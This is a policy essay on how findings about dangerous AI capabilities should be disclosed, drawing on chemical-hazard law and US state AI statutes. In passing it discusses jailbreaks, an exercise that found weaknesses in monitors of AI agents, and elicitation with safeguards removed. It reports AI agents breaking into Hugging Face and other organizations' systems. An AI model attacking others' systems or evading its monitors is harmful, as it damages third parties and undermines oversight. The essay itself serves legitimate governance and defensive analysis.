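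Findings can be public by default and still be published after a delay. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a researcher privately tells the maker about a flaw, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Bommasani and colleagues recommend much the same for AI. In their view, general information about risks can be public, especially if other models have already shown those risks, but anyone who finds a specific flaw should first warn the people able to fix it. They often prefer to tell the public rather than only officials, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. They also think AI companies could disclose much more without weakening security. That is plausible given how little most companies disclose, but Bommasani and colleagues don't measure it.

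### Telling only the government

The position that findings should go to governments rather than the public appears more often in company policies and statutes, such as California's rules on confidential incident reports, than in research papers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for a model that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The company says it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", but doesn't commit to publishing its evaluation reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes developers voluntarily briefing an agency about a new capability or early test results.

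The main argument for confidentiality is that the details of a test can help someone misuse a model. Officials can protect those details, and security agencies can suggest further tests or safeguards.

As with incident reports, companies may also disclose more in confidence. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list reasons besides bad publicity why developers hold back: competitors could exploit commercial information, and a report could increase the company's legal liability. They also warn that requiring developers by law to disclose test results might deter some from testing rigorously. This is a serious objection to compulsory publication, because companies that don't look for dangerous capabilities would have no findings to publish.

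But confidentiality helps only if companies actually report and officials can respond. The policy quoted above lets the company decide what any report contains, and the assessment gave it only 50 percent for sharing results. Kolt and colleagues think a government body needs good information security, technical expertise, the power to act, and independence before it receives such reports.

### Graded disclosure

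Kolt and colleagues propose giving the government the most information, including how developers train their models. Independent experts would also receive test results and information about incidents and safeguards, as would other developers that submit their own reports. Reports to experts and other developers could leave out the reporting company's name, and a law could protect companies from liability for what they report.

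The proposal doesn't include the general public among the recipients. Its grades of disclosure also seem to depend more on commercial value than on danger. In its biology example, only the government sees evaluations of a model's general scientific skill, but the government, competitors and experts all see the results of tests for weapons risk. This is a sensible way to help developers solve shared problems without giving away business secrets, but it is less useful for deciding what is too dangerous to publish.

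The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) covers tests of whether AI could help with biological threats. It sorts the information into what companies should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Companies would share a finding more widely only if they were highly confident that it was safe. Bommasani and colleagues instead lean toward publishing general findings. The two approaches may lead to opposite decisions when nobody can predict what a finding will lead to.

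*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a version of graded disclosure that does include the public. It is a checklist of 28 items that developers should report about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities, such as the number of questions and how people did on the same test. A developer can leave out a hazardous detail if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the public report. The paper blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in one sample test question, but readers can still see what kind of task it is and how hard it is compared with the other questions.

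In the chemical reading rooms, residents can see the full scenario under supervision. Under STREAM, people can instead read an incomplete report at home, but have to trust someone who has seen the rest. STREAM's approach is probably better for AI, since few readers could interpret the missing details, and a single person who copied them out could do a lot of damage.

### Four tests from the chemical dispute

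The arguments over worst-case scenarios suggest asking four questions about any finding:

1. Does it help an attacker more than a defender, as a national ranking of plants might?
2. Can an attacker reach the hazard, as with a tank at a fixed address?
3. Can anyone reduce the hazard before publication, as a water company can by replacing its chlorine?
4. Is the fact already known, or easy to work out from public information?

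The table applies these tests to four kinds of AI finding. A *hosted* model runs on the developer's servers, so its users never have the weights.

| Finding | Who benefits more? | Can an attacker reach the hazard? | Can anyone reduce it first? | Is it already known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model crossed a threshold | Defenders | Only with access to the model or its weights | Yes, by adding safeguards or limiting access | Often guessable once the model is released |
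| Its score in each domain | Defenders, if the domains are broad | Only with access to the model or its weights | Yes, by adding safeguards or limiting access | Users can measure some of it themselves |
| How testers drew the capability out | Attackers, if the account is exact | Often only with more access than ordinary users have | Sometimes, for a hosted model | General methods are; exact ones may not be |
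| Which safeguards fail | Attackers, until someone fixes the flaw | Yes, if the model is open to the public | Often for a hosted model, rarely for released weights | Depends on how hard the flaw is to find |

### A crossed threshold

If a hospital hears that a new model is unusually good at cyberattacks, it can hurry to fix weaknesses in its systems. McCaslin and colleagues argue more generally that early results about dangerous capabilities give other people time to prepare. Attackers learn only which model to try, and they could probably guess that the newest ones are the most capable.

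An unreleased model is a harder case. Outsiders can't use it unless they steal it, but announcing a dangerous capability shows thieves that the weights are worth stealing. This is an *attention hazard*, a risk created by pointing people toward a harmful possibility. A company could reasonably tell the government immediately and take a few weeks to tighten its security before telling the public. Waiting until release would be harder to justify because models can do harm before then, as when OpenAI agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face.

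An announcement also needs some explanation. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In their hypothetical example, undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test about solving laboratory problems. The test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60 percent almost certainly lacks the skill. A higher score proves little, so the developer would need to run more tests. Publishing this reasoning helps readers judge the company's decision while revealing almost nothing useful to attackers.

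### Scores in each domain

The main question about scores is how finely to break them down. Suppose a model solves 34 of 100 hacking tasks, with 10 tasks for each of the 10 stages of an attack. The total lets readers compare models. A breakdown by stage might show that the model solved nine tasks at one stage and none at another. Attackers would learn where the model could save them work, and defenders would learn which stage to watch.

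Whether publishing a finding helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast each can act. A software company can sometimes fix a weakness in days, but developing a vaccine takes far longer. AI developers could therefore reasonably publish more detailed scores for cyberattack capabilities than for biological weapons capabilities.

People can test a released model themselves, but ordinary users can't easily find out what it does without its safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only tests with the safeguards on, and they recommend testing with and without them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three companies' reports with STREAM, adds that publishing results lets outsiders examine the methods and improve a young science.

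Another reason for secrecy is that a developer that has the test questions could train its model on them. Hall and colleagues note that people tend to game a measure once they know that important decisions depend on it. Testers can avoid this by publishing the scores and a few sample questions while keeping the other questions private.

### How testers drew the capability out

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or further training. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. An exact description of such a method is more like instructions for bringing out a dangerous capability than a measurement of it.

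Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, because a low score can come from a harmless model or a weak test. A report could say, for example, that the testers removed the safeguards, gave the model a command line, trained it further and allowed 100 attempts at each task, but leave out the prompts and training examples. An outside expert could read those privately and say whether a determined attacker would probably have done better than the testers.

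Transcripts, the records of what a model wrote during a test, raise the same problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that full transcripts help outside evaluators spot incorrect methods and misleading results, but may reveal hazardous information. It suggests redacting sensitive passages that aren't central to the result. That won't always work, because in a test of weapons knowledge the dangerous answer may itself be the result. In such cases, someone trustworthy has to read the unredacted transcript.

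Some methods, such as letting a model try a task several times, are too well known to be worth hiding. Others require retraining the model, so publishing them might not help an ordinary user of a hosted model, but it could help someone who had stolen or downloaded the weights.

### Failing safeguards

Computer security's experience with disclosure applies most directly to safeguards. A *jailbreak*, a request that gets past a model's safeguards, is useful to an attacker immediately and much less useful once the developer has blocked it. Whoever finds one should therefore warn the developer first and publish later.

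Whether temporarily keeping a flaw secret protects anyone depends on how hard the flaw is to find. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users put the request in an unusual format. That flaw came to light only after release, and any curious user might have found it.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found several unknown weaknesses, some of them "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Publishing the non-obvious ones before Anthropic fixed them could have revealed flaws that attackers were unlikely to find themselves.

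Warning one developer about a jailbreak may not be enough because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a jailbreak for one model often works on others, including other companies' models. If a researcher warns only one developer and publishes as soon as that developer fixes the flaw, attackers can try the same jailbreak on the rest. Somebody would have to pass the warning to every affected company and set a common publication date. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI badly needed a system for this.

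Researchers also need permission to look for flaws. Companies' terms of use often prohibit such research, so a person who reports a flaw may lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Without it, the terms may deter the people most willing to warn a developer, but they won't stop criminals.

More basically, developers may be unable to fix the flaw. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by Sam Marks that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because its weaknesses, like biological ones, are hard to repair. Blocking one version of a jailbreak may leave many others working, and a researcher who waits for a complete fix could wait forever. The researcher could instead publish how often the safeguard fails and the general type of attack that defeats it, without explaining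 how to carry one out. Customers would then know not to rely on the safeguard, and the developer would have a reason to restrict the model.

### Where the chemical comparison misleads

A chlorine tank may stay in the same place for decades, so a published scenario could help an attacker for years. But a finding about a hosted model loses much of its value to attackers once the developer fixes or retires the model. This is a reason not to copy the 1999 Act, which allowed the government to restrict chemical scenarios indefinitely. An AI law could instead require developers to publish a withheld finding after, for example, six months, unless they show that the danger remains.

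AI developers also have more control over access than chemical plant operators do. A developer can cut off a suspicious user or withdraw a hosted model, but an operator can't stop strangers from learning where a plant is. Disclosing a hazard is therefore less risky for a hosted model than for a chemical tank, provided nobody has stolen the model's weights.

Releasing a model's weights ends this control. McCaslin and colleagues note that the decision is often irreversible, because the developer can't recall copies others have downloaded. If someone later publishes a way to draw out a dangerous capability, it may work on every copy. The best time to publish findings about such a model is therefore before its release, while the developer can still decide against it. Later warnings should go first to those who can protect possible targets, such as software companies or businesses that make DNA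 to order.

A capability in one company's AI model may appear in a competitor's within months, whereas a chlorine tank at one plant doesn't make a neighboring plant more likely to have one. In 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems. Keeping one model's capability secret may delay attackers only until a similar model appears, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and it denies defenders a warning that would have applied to both models.

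### Competition between developers

Publishing findings about a dangerous capability could encourage competitors to build it. A high score on a hacking test warns the public, but it may also attract customers who want to find flaws in their own software. The score shows other developers what is possible, and an account of the method could save them months of research.

This worry is strongest for unreleased models and for elicitation methods. Once a model is on sale, competitors can test it themselves, and its developer has probably advertised how well it writes software, a skill useful for hacking. Withholding the hacking score at that point would hide the danger from the public without hiding much from competitors.

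Publication could also make competition safer. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if companies had to publish their risk assessments and let outsiders verify them, a company that cut corners would stand out, creating a "race to the top". Kolt and colleagues likewise think mandatory reporting could discourage developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. Neither group tests the idea on AI companies, and the Toxics Release Inventory probably had only a modest effect, so these predictions call for caution. Still, developers are more reluctant to disclose when their competitors might not, so a rule that applied to all of them would remove one obstacle to disclosure.

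### Checking the developer's judgment

If findings stay inside a company, the business that profits from a model also decides whether it is too dangerous to sell. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years. Secrecy can cause trouble even when an AI developer is honest, because its staff may sincerely believe that a model falls below a threshold that outside experts would say it had crossed.

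Outsiders can check that judgment without publishing every detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators get nearly the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its employees have. The public could learn nothing about the review, learn only that it happened, or receive a summary or detailed report. Announcing a review without its findings could do harm, because people might assume the company had passed. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months, and want the company to say publicly which recommendations it will follow.

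The value of these reports depends on what the company can remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting companies redact for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other people's confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Commercial sensitivity is a worryingly broad reason, since it could cover news that a safeguard fails, which could hurt sales. Charnock and colleagues would let the evaluators control the text and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. That would be a useful addition to the state laws, which let companies redact their own reports.

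METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack under weaker terms. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Amodei has since promised evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised them employee-like access too.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but they would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst.

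Embedded evaluators could also help if compulsory publication discourages companies from testing. A company that fears a bad result can skip the test, but it gains less by skipping it if evaluators already have the model and can choose their own tests.

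## Who is the community when an AI hazard has no location?

A chemical leak mostly threatens people who live or work near the plant, so under EPCRA, reports about the plant go to a committee for its district. An AI agent can attack any computer it can reach online, so lawmakers have to decide who should get the warning instead. California, New York and Illinois mostly chose state officials. Several other groups could also use the information. The organizations whose computers agents might attack are probably best placed to use it, but current law gives them very little of it.

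### What a shared location does for neighbors

Officials can work out who is in danger from a chlorine tank by drawing a circle around it. The people inside the circle can practice evacuating, press the company to store less chlorine, oppose its next permit or, if they can afford it, move. They can take their concerns to the local emergency planning committee. They can also organize fairly easily, because they already share schools and a city council.

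Few residents use these advantages, and most committees rarely get a request for information. But location still helps people who never read a report, because the fire department knows what is in the tank and which streets to clear.

### No circle to draw

Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal had little in common except that OpenAI's agents could reach them over the internet. Their locations would not have shown beforehand that they were at risk.

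The state laws reflect this by applying to the model rather than the building it runs in. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads all three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, including practically every major frontier developer in the world. New Yorkers therefore get some protection from a model trained abroad.

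But people can't learn from such a broad law whether they are in more danger than someone else. A chemical inventory concerns the people on a few streets, while a report on a frontier model concerns about 20 million New Yorkers equally. They also face many models at once. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The closest equivalent to a geographic community may be the organizations that run a particular piece of software. If a model is unusually good at breaking into one kind of database, the hospitals that use that database are at risk wherever they are. The company that sells the database could warn its customers privately. Publishing a list of them would be a mistake, because attackers could use it to find targets.

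### What an individual can do

People who live near a chemical plant can escape the hazard by moving away, although moving is expensive. Someone who worries about AI agents can cancel a chatbot subscription, but their hospital will still keep their medical records on a computer that an agent might reach.

People can protect themselves a little by backing up their files or keeping some water and cash at home in case of a long power outage. This advice is sensible whichever model is most dangerous, so a new report about one model will rarely change what an individual should do. The report is more useful to someone who runs a network and has to decide this week which flaw to fix.

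Residents also have no permit process in which to oppose a model. In New York and Illinois, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement before it operates a frontier model, but neither law makes it wait for approval or gives the public a hearing. A chemical company that wants to expand may need its neighbors' goodwill at the next zoning meeting, whereas an AI developer has much less reason to bargain with any particular town over its models.

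### State offices and bans on local rules

No local committee receives AI reports. The table shows who does, and how far cities and counties can make rules of their own.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
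| Who else may see them | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies | The legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies |
| Local rules on frontier AI | Barred if adopted since January 1, 2025, and specifically about how developers manage catastrophic risk | Not expressly barred | Barred |

The Illinois General Assembly made regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Illinois cities with *home rule* normally have broad powers to govern themselves, but the state constitution lets the legislature remove particular powers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the clause the legislature used.

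California's SB 53 also contains a ban on local rules, as its text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, shows, although both Davis Wright Tremaine and METR present the ban as a distinctive feature of Illinois law. California's ban is narrower. San Francisco couldn't write its own rules on how OpenAI prevents a catastrophe, but it might still regulate other things that AI companies do. New York's RAISE Act doesn't explicitly ban local rules, but a court could find that it leaves no room for them.

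There are good reasons for these bans. A developer can't easily offer a different version of its model in every city, and few city governments employ anyone who could judge a capability test. But these reasons are weaker for rules that only require a company to share information. Chicago probably couldn't order developers to notify its emergency office when an agent broke into the city's water system, even though this wouldn't require changing the model. EPCRA, by contrast, expressly leaves state and local law in place.

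Local officials may still hear about an incident that is about to kill or seriously injure someone, because the developer's 24-hour warning could go to the city police. In less urgent cases, New York's office has the most freedom to share information. It may send incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use to other government bodies, presumably including cities.

### Diffuse victims and persistent chemicals

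People who don't know they share a hazard can't organize against it. The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* looks for lessons in PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment. Like those of AI hazards, the victims of PFAS are hard to identify. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals spread into raincoats, food packaging, drinking water and people's blood. Exposure makes some diseases more likely but doesn't make everyone ill, so a single patient has great difficulty showing that PFAS caused their cancer.

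The essay predicts that some harms from AI will build up in the same way. When a hiring system rejects an applicant outright, the applicant at least knows it. But if the system ranks certain people slightly lower every time they apply for a job, they are unlikely to notice, even though the damage may be just as serious.

Environmental law has some experience with victims like these. The essay cites Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up contaminated sites, and toxic tort cases, in which courts have had to decide when to presume that a chemical caused an illness and when to make the company prove otherwise. It also draws on a 1983 National Research Council report that divided the study of a risk into four stages. One stage, exposure assessment, determines who comes into contact with a hazard and how much. Developers' findings on capability thresholds cover little of this, because they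 address what a model can do and not who would be exposed to the hazard.

The comparison is imperfect by the essay's own account. Regulators deal with a reasonably finite set of chemicals, and the physics of radiation doesn't change. But companies keep releasing new AI models, and a minor change can make a model much safer or more dangerous. Restricting a system that writes and summarizes also raises free expression questions that restricting industrial chemicals doesn't.

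The comparison with PFAS fits biased hiring better than the risks covered by the state laws, which count only harm from a single incident. Even with PFAS, there was at one stage an identifiable local community. Residents' lawsuit over drinking water contaminated by a DuPont plant in West Virginia led to a study of about 69,000 exposed people, which produced much of the evidence on health effects. Researchers could test those people's blood and compare the results with their medical histories. People harmed by AI agents have no common local source of exposure, such as a water supply, and there is no equivalent of a blood test to identify them.

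### Organizations that agents might attack

A hospital, bank or software host has the most immediate use for a warning. If it learned which flaw an agent had exploited and which internet addresses the attack came from, it could fix the flaw, block the addresses and search its own logs for signs of the same attack. It would need these details within hours or days, and an anonymous yearly total would be of little use to it.

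The state laws give such organizations only what the public can read. All three let members of the public report incidents to the state, but the state doesn't have to share information with these organizations in return. Europe has the same gap. According to METR, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must tell businesses and users how to report an incident, which helps the developer and the regulator learn about attacks but doesn't warn the next target. A victim that finds out can still sue under ordinary law, because the state laws preserve existing remedies, but New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a new right to sue.

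Several American industries already have something like a local emergency planning committee. Hospitals, banks and power companies belong to *information sharing and analysis centers*, which pass warnings about cyberattacks among their members. These members are grouped by industry rather than location, and unlike most residents, they employ people who can act on a technical report. A state could require developers to notify the relevant center as well as the state office.

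New York might be able to do this without a new statute. The New York State Senate's text lets the state's AI office consider further reporting or publication requirements, and gives information after an incident and "sharing plans and protocols" as examples. A developer might argue that the phrase covers only sharing with the government. Still, this provision is the clearest opening in any of the three laws for warning possible victims.

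### Customers and investors

A *downstream developer* is a business that builds a product on someone else's model. With good information about the model's dangers, it could add its own filters, limit what an agent may access, or choose another supplier. A large customer could also demand better terms, which an individual subscriber can't.

Anyone, including customers, can read the transparency report. In Europe, the AI Act also requires developers to give documentation of what their models can and can't do to businesses that build on them. The American state laws don't require this.

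Relying on customers is a problem because their interests may differ from the victims'. A company that saves money by using agents for its programming work benefits even if those agents flood someone else's website with requests. City governments are an exception, because they buy software and also answer to the people who would suffer if the water system failed. A ban on local regulation may not stop a city from refusing to buy a model, so local governments could regain a little of their lost influence through purchasing.

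Investors who learned of an AI hazard could sell their shares, refuse to put in more money, or replace the managers. Federal securities law requires publicly traded companies to tell shareholders about risks that could significantly affect their investment. The risk of an attack that would badly harm strangers but cost the developer little might not qualify. Large investors in a private company can usually negotiate for more information, but they have no duty to pass it on.

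The state laws don't give investors any reports of their own. In New York and Illinois, officials will learn who owns at least 5 percent of a private developer, but this disclosure doesn't entitle those owners to any information about its models. All three laws also exclude falls in share value from property damage. If an incident cut a developer's market value by $2 billion and did $100 million of damage to other people's property, only the $100 million would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

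### Employees

Employees are closest to the hazard and may know about it long before anyone outside does. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a danger. It also requires a large developer to let them raise concerns anonymously, update them every month on what it is doing in response, and inform its officers and directors at least every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine describes these duties as Illinois additions, but AGORA's text of SB 53 contains nearly the same words.

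If such an employee sues over retaliation in California, they first have to show that their report more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee wins, the court may order the developer to pay their lawyers. METR points out that California's general whistleblower law also protects the company's other employees in the state if they report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency.

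The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's ordinary labor law protects workers who tell a public body about a serious danger to public health or safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's statement that New York has no whistleblower provisions is therefore true of the Act but not of state law as a whole.

These rules send information to officials and managers, and it reaches the people in danger only by chance. Suppose an engineer in California notices that an agent has broken into a small company's server. SB 53 wouldn't clearly protect the engineer for telling the state, because the break-in may involve neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation of the law. It wouldn't protect the engineer for telling the small company. Covering contractors and former employees, as Newsom's experts recommend, would protect more potential witnesses but wouldn't change whom they can safely tell.

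### Researchers and journalists

Researchers and journalists can do for AI what the Scorecard website did for toxic releases, by collecting figures from scattered documents and explaining them to people who would never read the originals. They can also notice when a company's account changes from one report to the next.

Researchers have to work from the published documents because all three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. EPA lets qualified researchers see the full chemical scenarios as long as they don't share them. None of the state AI laws gives researchers a similar right, although a researcher could learn a great deal from a confidential file of incidents from several companies.

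When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions each year, it must consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. That list doesn't include hospitals, utilities or any other group chosen because AI might harm it. A local emergency planning committee, by contrast, must include community groups.

### State governments

State officials get more information than any other outsiders, and they can investigate, sue, propose laws and warn people. In theory they represent everyone in the state, including those who have never heard of a frontier model. But they can act on an incident only if they hear about it and understand it, and the state itself thought the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify for a report.

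A state is also a poor match for this community, because it includes far more than the few organizations a particular agent might attack, and those organizations are spread over an area larger than the state. California's office could have received a report about the Medicare portal without having a clear duty to tell Australia.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test whether the law recognizes a community without a location. The state is suing partly for public nuisance, which traditionally covers things like smoke and blocked roads. California's civil code defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or neighborhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. The state could argue that the people and organizations OpenAI's agents affected are a considerable number, even though they aren't near one another. OpenAI could answer that these were separate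 incidents with separate victims.

### How much the neighbors mattered

One could object that none of this matters much, because the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) seems to have worked largely without neighbors acting on it. House prices near factories hardly changed when the figures came out. The more convincing explanations for the fall in releases involve state regulators, the companies' own managers and, less certainly, investors. All three groups exist for AI as well.

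This is a good objection about public pressure, but location also helped some of the other groups. State regulators had authority over the plants in their state, and plants with more newspapers nearby got more press coverage.

The objection is much weaker for emergency planning, which depends almost entirely on location. An evacuation plan is useless unless it lists the streets to empty. The state AI laws require reports to a state office, which in California and Illinois is an emergency agency, but they don't provide for a recipient who knows whom to call. California's Office of Emergency Services could probably find the right hospital contact after an attack, but it would be better to have a list beforehand, as a local committee does for the schools and hospitals around a plant.

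### Data centers

The buildings where AI models run do have neighbors, who may worry about noise, water, electricity bills and exhaust from backup generators. Under EPCRA, data centers must report stored chemicals like any other site. Diesel weighs about 7 pounds a gallon, so about 1,400 gallons is enough to reach the 10,000-pound threshold for the yearly inventory. A data center with 20 generators and 2,000 gallons of fuel for each would store 280,000 pounds. Large banks of lead-acid batteries can also trigger a report, because they contain sulfuric acid, an extremely hazardous substance with a reporting threshold of 500 pounds. The local committee and the fire department would get both figures. The TRI ordinarily leaves data centers out because data processing isn't one of its covered industries.

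California has been slower to require disclosure of water and power. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 57, a law on data centers' energy use, but vetoed AB 93, a bill on their water supply, according to Hanson Bridgett's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed Data Center Law Relating to Water Supply*. In 2026 the Legislature sent him seven bills on data centers, including proposals for more disclosure of water and energy use, according to Liou (2026) in *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom*. Another, SB 887, would require environmental impact reports, according to KTVU's *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills*. CalMatters reported in November that Newsom had signed bills to protect people living near data centers, but it did not list the bills.

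Such disclosure is more useful to neighbors if they can see figures for their own data center. According to DLA Piper (2026), one of the bills, as it stood in May, would require a company applying for certain permits to report its yearly water use, and officials could use the figure in an environmental review. Residents could then debate the figure while the town could still reject the project. But the state would publish its yearly data only in anonymous, combined form, so neighbors might not be able to check later whether the company had kept to its estimate.

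Local bodies also need people who can use the figures. The Santa Clara Valley Water District, which sells water wholesale in an area with many data centers, supported two of the water bills because it wanted better information for planning. LAist reported that Michael Kiparsky, a water expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the bills "necessary, but not sufficient" and expected small communities with few staff to struggle even with more data.

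None of these figures measures what the models inside can do. Electricity use gives at most a rough idea of how much training is possible. At 3 × 10^11 operations per joule, a plausible figure for recent chips, 10^26 operations take about 3.3 × 10^14 joules, which a 100-megawatt data center uses in about 39 days. But it would use the same amount answering customers' questions for 39 days, and its electricity use would be the same whether the model was harmless or could break into a bank. If the town refused the data center, it would save its water, but the developer could train the model somewhere else, and the model's agents could still reach the town's computers.
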